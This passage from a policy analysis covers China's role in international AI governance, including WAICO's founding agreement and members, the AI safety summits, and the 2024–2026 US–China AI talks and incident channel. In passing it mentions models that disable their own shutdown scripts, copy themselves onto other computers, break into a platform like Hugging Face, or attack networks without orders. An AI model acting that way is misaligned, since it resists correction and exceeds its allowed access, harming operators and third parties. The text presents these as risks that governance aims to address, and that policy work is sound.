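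The claim that Washington was behind the proposal is harder to defend. Donald Trump dismissed the calls on 14 September, ten days before he was due to meet Xi, and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. He said America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Trump had therefore rejected at least the part of Amodei's proposal that called for slowing down.

Amodei's self-interest also doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger, since Anthropic could profit from a slowdown that the world needs. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken, which partly answers the complaint that the companies only talk. Thorbecke also argued that China must work with other countries on the threats they can agree on if it hopes to lead the world in AI. Cyberattacks would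 be an obvious place to start, since Chen and the Five Eyes had described them in nearly the same terms.

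## International summits and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has had several chances to work with other governments on the dangers of AI since November 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. It has signed most of the broad declarations but has taken little part in joint testing of advanced models. It has also built its own institutions, most recently the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026.

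### What China signed and what it stayed out of

Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit was controversial. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts that China joined the United States, Britain, the European Union and twenty-five other countries in signing a declaration on frontier AI. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". So more than two years before Xi spoke publicly about AI getting out of control, Chinese diplomats had accepted that it could cause catastrophic harm.

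The declaration imposed no obligations. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

| Meeting | Result | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley, second day | Agreement on government testing | Not in the group | Joined |
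| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI safety | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Not a member | First chair |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The Seoul statement was more specific than the Bletchley one, because the ministers who signed it agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would count as severe. China did not sign, for reasons that are unclear. One Chinese company, Zhipu, did sign a separate set of promises in Seoul, which called on developers to publish safety plans with their own risk thresholds. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit. Between the two summits, seventeen Chinese companies signed the pledge on AI *anquan*, which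 Singer and colleagues regard as China's domestic version of the Seoul promises. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised the pledge.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". China signed, but the text dealt more with access to AI and its effects on society than with catastrophe, so the signature is weak evidence that China feared frontier models. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and Britain both endorsed a voluntary declaration, but the American delegation had come mainly to sell American technology. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) quotes a White House adviser who wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards.

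China is most clearly absent from the international network of AI safety institutes. These government-backed bodies study and test advanced models, and the network lets them compare methods. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. A country outside the network can still read published test results, but it has less say in how members decide what counts as a dangerous model.

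### The body that China presents as its safety institute

China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Chinese scientists had called for a national institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Over the following months, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai bid to become it, and some websites already claimed to represent it. The organisers eventually combined existing institutions in a network, so the government did not have to choose a winner.

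The members that Singer and colleagues describe include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry think tank that later gave loss of control a medium-low priority. The China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the ministry, is an unusual member because it had done little on AI risk before. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. It may be there to provide office support, or to argue for industrial growth among people who worry about safety.

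Several of those people are very worried about AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council and has signed international statements about losing control of AI. Zeng Yi, who is also involved, warned the UN Security Council about human extinction.

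The association is much weaker than its members. As of mid-2025 it didn't appear to have staff, research teams or a budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. It doesn't test models, though three of its members do. Its main job was to represent China in conversations with foreign institutes.

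It is unclear how far CnAISDA represents the state. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became its public champion, wrote that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found such claims credible but couldn't identify which agency was behind it, though they thought it might be the NDRC. CnAISDA can probably exchange testing methods with foreigners and pass their ideas on to Chinese officials. But Singer and colleagues found nothing to suggest that it could commit the government to an agreement or make DeepSeek hand over a model for testing.

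The document that the association presented in Paris was surprisingly bold. It called for agreed danger levels that would give early warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for the ability to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The second demand is hard to reconcile with China's enthusiasm for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Around the same time, Fu Ying defended such models against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who has warned about them. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily.

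The association's Chinese and English texts differ slightly. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first, possibly to suit each audience. In the Paris document, the English version calls for joint action against "manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", while the Chinese version mentions only making and spreading false information. The wording for foreigners is more political here, so this difference may just be due to loose translation.

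Foreign institutes have their own reasons for caution. The Beijing Academy is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and American officials worry that technical cooperation could improve China's military capabilities. Singapore has nevertheless worked with the academy on testing AI systems for weaknesses. Interest in AI safety was also shifting elsewhere by the time CnAISDA appeared. France and India had announced their own safety institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

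### China's proposals at the United Nations

The Chinese government prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, where poorer countries are the majority. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. China (2025) resubmitted the text to a UN commission two years later. The text calls AI's risks hard to foresee and asks governments to give development and security equal weight. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and measures that break up the supply chain, a complaint about American chip controls.

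In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a "Group of Friends" on building AI skills and infrastructure, which Basu says includes eighty countries and UN entities. Consensus was easy to reach because few governments will vote against helping poor countries use a new technology, so it doesn't show that they accept Chinese ideas about speech.

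In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan's thirteen points cover computing infrastructure and data standards as well as safety, and it calls the United Nations the "main channel" for AI governance. Digital Watch's English text, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, lists respect for sovereignty and a focus on development ahead of security in its guiding principles.

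Chinese experts have asked far more of the UN than Chinese leaders have. A report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, noted that only a few countries took part in cross-border testing of frontier models. It proposed a UN-centred system with shared tests, early warnings, and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of a model. The CAC organises the conference, so its officials almost certainly knew of the report. But according to Concordia AI, the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety.

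The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks that these UN efforts cannot produce binding rules and that this makes an organisation like WAICO much more important.

### What WAICO can do

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony attended by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a Caixin report, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules from outside the UN system. That is legally correct, because WAICO is an independent organisation, but the agreement also requires it to promote "convergence" with the UN's work, and China has good reason to bring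 the members' common positions to the UN.

According to Magliveras's article-by-article account of the agreement, WAICO is to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal jointly with AI's risks. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI, although the Chinese government called for weapons to stay under human control in its November 2025 arms control white paper. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, coordinating rules and technical standards, and building open-source software together.

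Under these functions, WAICO cannot inspect laboratories, test models or punish members. Magliveras suggests that it might one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty. That is conceivable, but imposing standards would go far beyond coordinating them, and governments that joined for training courses may not welcome the change.

A Council of all WAICO members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council has a quorum of two thirds of the members and tries to reach consensus. If it fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if only 20 attended and all of them voted, 14 votes would be enough (Magliveras says 13, but that is slightly less than two thirds of 20). China has no veto under these rules, but it may not need one, since WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and China is by far the strongest AI power among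 the members.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a three-member WAICO could meet with two members and make a decision with a single vote if the other member abstains. China's legislature has ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that cites a Foreign Ministry briefing in November. The ministry's spokesman said China was "taking the lead", so WAICO probably still needed two more ratifications then.

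Members will pay according to a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that sorts countries into contribution classes. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council agrees and the money doesn't distort its aims. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the body that discusses standards for its products. Members can leave with a year's notice.

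### Who joined

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, the 29 founders and eight that signed soon afterwards:

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam, Iran |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
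| Europe | 3 | Serbia, Belarus, Georgia |

By mid-August, 38 countries had joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to a Chinese estimate repeated by SESEC, the 37 founders cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone accounts for a large part of the population. The list does not include India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or any member of the European Union. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all the founders as countries of the Global South, although they include Russia, which is not usually counted as one.

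Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no conditions, and the Council decides whom to admit. It can also accept non-members as observers, which might suit a Western government that wants to listen without joining. A month before the signing, China had welcomed "all parties", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

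*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both camps. Kenya already belongs to both, in a sense, as a founding member of WAICO and of the network of safety institutes.

### Sovereignty and each country's own path

China repeatedly raises national sovereignty in its texts on AI. The 2023 Initiative asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying them with AI products. In July 2026, days after the WAICO signing, China submitted a paper on cyber governance to a UN meeting in New York. The paper says that countries should "respect each other's digital sovereignty" and have the right to "independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development".

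This language comes from China's diplomacy about the internet. For years Beijing has promoted "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state may control the internet within its borders, which would justify the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. An earlier statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs linked cyber sovereignty to the right to choose one's own path of digital development. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance in the Digital Intelligence Age* (2026), the ministry's announcement of the new paper, presents digital sovereignty as the next step after cyber sovereignty.

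The principle protects censorship. Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold core socialist values. If another government objects that this violates freedom of expression, China can reply that it has chosen its own path and that outsiders should respect that choice. It could give the same answer to an international test that penalized models for refusing to discuss Tiananmen.

A Chinese scholar quoted in the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) applied the idea to alignment. She accepted that alignment must deal with "universal technical risks" but objected to "enforcing a singular ideological template". The distinction is useful because governments could agree on how to stop a model from copying itself onto other computers without agreeing on what it may say about the Party. It is harder to apply to a risk like disinformation, where the technical task of detecting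 false claims depends on who decides what is false.

The 2023 Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social order. Many democracies would agree, because they have had trouble with foreign propaganda themselves. But Chinese officials interpret these terms much more broadly, and might count a foreign chatbot that gave Chinese users an accurate history of the 1989 protests as interference.

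Other governments can also use these principles against China, though Beijing probably did not intend this. If a supplier must respect its customers' sovereignty, Estonia has a good case for objecting to DeepSeek's answers about Estonian security.

Many countries like the sovereignty clauses for their own reasons. Basu points out that democracies such as India and Indonesia also shut down the internet or block content, so China doesn't have to persuade them that a state may control information. A country that buys Chinese telecoms equipment and American chips may also want both superpowers to stop telling it what to buy.

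Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security targets American export controls. Magliveras doesn't list it among WAICO's purposes and functions, but the July paper, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), makes related complaints. It says that global supply chains have been "deliberately severed", and it rejects "small-circle governance", meaning rules made by exclusive groups of countries.

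The objection is hard to take at face value from a government that defines its own national security so broadly. Chinese officials could answer that sovereignty lets each state define security as broadly as it likes at home, and that security measures become a problem only when they hurt other countries. That answer is at least consistent, though it also permits China's most common measure, censorship, while condemning America's, export controls.

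The rule may soon become inconvenient for China too. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download the companies' models. If Beijing restricted downloads for security reasons, poorer countries that had built services on those models would have the same complaint about China that China has about the United States.

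Chatham House also argues that China's calls for AI to stay under human control effectively mean control by Party bodies such as the CAC. This is a fair description of who would be in charge inside China, but the technical guidance behind the phrase discusses models that disable their own shutdown scripts, which would be a problem for any government.

### A voice for poorer countries or a rival bloc

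Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to People's Daily's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, also stresses that WAICO gives poorer countries more of a voice. These countries do have a grievance, since most of them had no part in the network of safety institutes and few have companies that could build a large model. WAICO gives each of them a vote, and China offers training, cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings.

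China's help is modest so far. It has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Even if they all went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. Chinese AI models are probably worth more than the training. Chatham House reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, and a ministry in Senegal can run one without asking Beijing for permission or paying a licence fee.

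Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO seems to be mostly a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that people have been too quick to see it as a rule-making body. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety by pressing for better testing of Chinese models.

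Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, disagrees in the same collection. Caster argues that organisations shape what counts as normal by training officials, setting standards and bringing governments together, and that WAICO can do this without replacing any existing body. Members who get used to the Chinese approach can then promote it elsewhere. Caster takes sovereignty in this setting to mean deference to state control of information, and thinks Europe should treat Serbia's membership as a warning.

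In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) worry more about business. They expect the spread of Chinese standards to help Chinese companies export their models and to raise American companies' costs of competing. This may well happen, but a country can gain from cheaper Chinese models even if American firms lose, so their argument doesn't show that WAICO harms its members.

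The bloc reading assumes that members will follow China's lead. Basu doubted this in May 2026, writing that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed, even though they used its products and attended its seminars. Two months later 29 governments signed up, so that part is out of date. Basu's broader point has held up better. Many of these countries want development money, dislike ideological quarrels and see some value in human rights safeguards. Joining WAICO requires little of them, and they don't have to give any of that up. Their votes on AI at the United Nations over the next few years will be a better test of whether they follow China than their signatures in Shanghai.

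WAICO's membership matters more than its ideology for addressing the dangers of frontier models. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. If they agreed on strict rules for the most powerful models, almost all the companies affected would be Chinese, and the rules would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. The network of safety institutes, by contrast, includes the United States but not China.

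## Talks between China and the United States, 2024 to 2026

No international body that tests frontier models includes both China and the United States, so the two governments have had to discuss those models directly. After a meeting, each usually publishes its own account, called a readout. Both governments are willing to publicly support a point that appears in both readouts. If only one readout includes a point, the other government may have rejected it or considered it less important.

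| Meeting | In both accounts | Only in the Chinese account | Only in the American account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Constructive talks on AI risks | Protest against American restrictions | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No major addition on AI | No major addition on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | A "consensus" on AI | Nothing on AI |
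| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | No major addition on AI | Agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed advanced AI | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | "Guardrails" and humans in military decisions, both only in spoken remarks |

### Geneva and Lima

Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in California six months earlier. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no examples. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI and had called for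 the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither side announced an agreement or a date for another round.

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by Chinese scholars, Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao writes that the Geneva talks made AI a standing item in official dialogue. That is generous, because Biden left office without a second round, and the next session that Chinese state media counted as an AI dialogue took place in September 2026.

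Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published this in nearly the same words, which makes it their best-documented agreement on AI.

The Lima wording is also narrow. Sun calls it a "clear red line" and describes it as keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but the leaders mentioned only the decision to use them. Qi Haotian of Peking University points out in the same collection that the problem isn't just who decides to launch, because AI is "embedded" at many points in the systems that feed information to commanders. A president could make the decision personally and still be acting on a false warning from an AI system. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022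 to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing and executing such a decision, whereas the Lima wording doesn't cover the actions that inform it.

Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that both sides should instead break the process down into steps, work out what could go wrong at each, and look for limits both can accept. Sun also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle. Britain and France have in effect adopted it, so the main gain would be Russia's agreement.

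The Lima statement has no provision for checking compliance, and both sides gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither was known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. It is probably most useful as a starting point for later negotiators, because both governments have already accepted its wording.

### The 2026 dialogue

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the leaders agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xiao and colleagues. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but not AI. The White House wrote it to advertise jobs and exports, so the omission doesn't show that there was no agreement. China evidently wanted the agreement on record. On 24 July a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China was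 ready to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, as Beijing News reported.

The two governments next discussed AI in New York on 20 September, at trade talks between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Americans proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents, and Beijing accepted within the week. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal excluded chip export controls.

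Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The Chinese government then published eight points of agreement, which China Central Television carried in full. In the seventh, the two sides agree to set up an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", to hold the next round in November, and to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), lists the same three AI commitments.

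The White House fact sheet, as summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), matched them closely. Both governments have therefore put the dialogue and the channel in writing, though in separate documents rather than a joint text.

The two governments use different terms for AI. The White House said that they had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". When a reporter asked about this, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied only that it "attaches importance" to the American term and "respects" it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Trump speaks of "super intelligence" (超级智能) and Xi of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

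Xi and Trump also talked about AI differently. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that the talks went ahead even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

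On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China was changing its position. The reporter said the new mechanism looked more American than Chinese, since China had wanted broad multilateral rules and the United States preferred a limited arrangement for safety and warnings. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun didn't answer directly. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue. The reporter had a point about who designed the mechanism, but China can warn the United States about a rogue model and still take its larger proposals to the UN.

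The summit left other disputes over technology unresolved, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) observed.

### Who runs the dialogue, and whether it has met

The New York session is the only one that has clearly taken place. Chinese state radio called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva talks, more than two years earlier, were held outside that mechanism.

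Bessent and He Lifeng led those consultations and appear to lead the AI dialogue as well. This is a big change from Geneva, where diplomats and security officials were in charge. He Lifeng is a vice premier, so he has far more power than the officials Americans usually meet to discuss AI. The trade teams also meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the talks on AI, and either side could offer cooperation on safety in exchange for something else.

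It isn't clear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He Lifeng was at the Shenzhen meeting, but the Chinese readout mentions neither a separate session on AI nor any exchange of testing methods.

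### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent has said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. As of 17 November, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

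The larger problem is the lack of a threshold for which incidents to report. For example, it is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The target was a company's platform, not a Chinese network, but developers all over the world use it, including Chinese ones. Without a definition, each government will decide for itself which incidents are serious, and each has reason to stay quiet about an incident that embarrasses it or reveals what its best models can do.

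A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. The companies find out first, and China's 2023 rules don't cover a model that its developer is still testing in private.

Qi Haotian had a sensible proposal for such a channel months before the two governments agreed to create one. Its purpose would not be to resolve a crisis or settle blame. Officials would use it only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Qi suggests a minimal message with five items:

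- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused it
- any signs that someone faked it
- what the sender has done to stop it spreading

These measures do not require either side to hand over a model or explain how it works. They would be most useful when an AI agent attacks a network without orders, because the victim's government might otherwise mistake the attack for an act of war.

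Dong Ting of Tsinghua, another contributor, compares such arrangements to the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link the following June and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. It gave leaders a little more time, though it didn't settle any of their disputes.

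A hotline call between the two governments could go unanswered in a crisis. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon, which may help. But the memorandum is separate from the AI channel, so if an AI system damaged a power grid, officials would first have to work out which line to use.

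### "Guardrails" and military decisions in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In the Chinese readout, published by Xinhua, Xi says in a single sentence on AI that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence comes after his remarks on drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telecoms fraud. *Anquan* could mean safety or security here, and Xi names no specific risk, but "under human control" suggests that he was concerned about more than hacking.

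According to the same readout, Trump wants the two countries to cooperate more on "agricultural products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". That sounds more like a business offer than a warning. The readout has nothing about guardrails or military decisions.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", Thorbecke reported in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum" guardrails and adds that the leaders didn't go into what superintelligence means. On the same day, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump could consistently reject global regulation and still want an understanding with China. But nobody has said what the guardrails are, so neither country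 could break them yet.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

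These are two different rules. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck by itself breaks the first but probably not the second, because destroying one truck is hardly a major action. "Involved" is also a weak word. In the Iran war, AI helped to choose targets, and an officer who approved a long list of them in a few minutes was still involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

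The agreement doesn't seem to be in writing either. The White House published a summary of the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), on the day Bessent spoke. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

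Bessent probably had some basis for his account. Beijing has long called for military AI to stay under human control, and a Pentagon directive requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Xi may have said something about weapons that the Chinese readout omitted, or Bessent may have applied Xi's general remark about human control to the military. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is still the firmer commitment, because China published it too.

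Chinese specialists expected the two militaries to agree on little more than principles. Before the 2026 summits, Sun advised both sides to develop the principles they already shared and not to rush into substantive military talks or technical cooperation. Qi thought neither side would willingly give up an advantage in military AI.

### Chips, distillation and export controls

American controls on advanced chips are the oldest obstacle. In Geneva, China protested against American restrictions, and its technical experts now list export controls among the risks of AI. Washington tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) lists new export controls among the main issues there.

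Still, in September China accepted the incident channel even though chips were not up for negotiation. So Beijing is willing to discuss safety without first getting its way on chips, at least when an agreement requires little of it. Exchanging test methods will be harder. Developers can use a good test of whether a model can hack a network to make the model better at hacking, so American officials who are trying to slow China's progress will hesitate to share one.

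The dispute over distillation makes this worse. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

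Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

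Both governments have a case. The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard, but the American complaint is that companies used it on a huge scale and against the owners' terms. Even if they did, Chinese developers might still have made most of their progress without it. The dispute makes trust difficult in the dialogue, because American officials are being asked to discuss the testing of advanced models with a government whose companies they accuse of copying them.

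On 16 October China proposed export controls of its own. The commerce ministry's draft would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and other open-source exports would get simplified licences. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

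The exemptions suggest that Beijing doesn't want to give up the influence it gains from open models. But the draft weakens China's complaint about American export controls, because the ministry's stated reason for it is to prevent misuse, which is also a reason Americans give for their controls. The draft could also help the talks, because if both countries control the export of dangerous capabilities, their officials will have to define those capabilities and could compare definitions.

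### What experts can pass on

Track 2 dialogues are talks between experts, such as scholars and retired military officers, who don't officially represent their governments. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019. Their dialogue began before the official talks in Geneva and continued after the official talks lapsed.

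Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, writes that Track 2 discussions have covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and ways for the two countries to build confidence in each other. The Tsinghua-Brookings group has also published three reports on terminology. Terminology matters because negotiators can easily agree on a sentence containing a word like *anquan* and mean different things by it.

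These experts can't make binding commitments, but they can give officials an agreed vocabulary, a list of scenarios, or a draft such as Qi's five-part message. They can also find out privately which ideas the other side would reject. Sun suggests that the experts discuss which other strategic weapons the Lima principle should cover before governments take up the question.

It is harder to establish whether officials listen. Qi claims that Track 2 talks have had "tangible policy impacts", but gives no example. He says experts must still break through "bureaucratic barriers" to get their findings into military decisions. Before Trump's May visit, Xiao had called for better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing, and by November Bessent was promising both. Xiao may have had some influence, but Washington proposed the alerts in September, and the idea is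 obvious enough that American officials could have thought of it themselves.

### Information control and the Party's rule

Neither government has said that information control or the Party's hold on power was on the agenda of any of these AI talks. The closest reported topic was the American complaint in Geneva about Chinese misuse of AI, which could have meant surveillance or propaganda, but the White House didn't specify. None of the joint commitments mention the danger that the state security minister ranked first, which was hostile forces using AI to turn Chinese people against each other.

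The experts have mostly avoided disinformation too. Dong writes that it has "barely entered the conversation" in years of dialogues between the two countries, even though those dialogues covered military AI, frontier models, biosecurity and cybersecurity. When disinformation does come up in international discussions, it is usually as an accusation.

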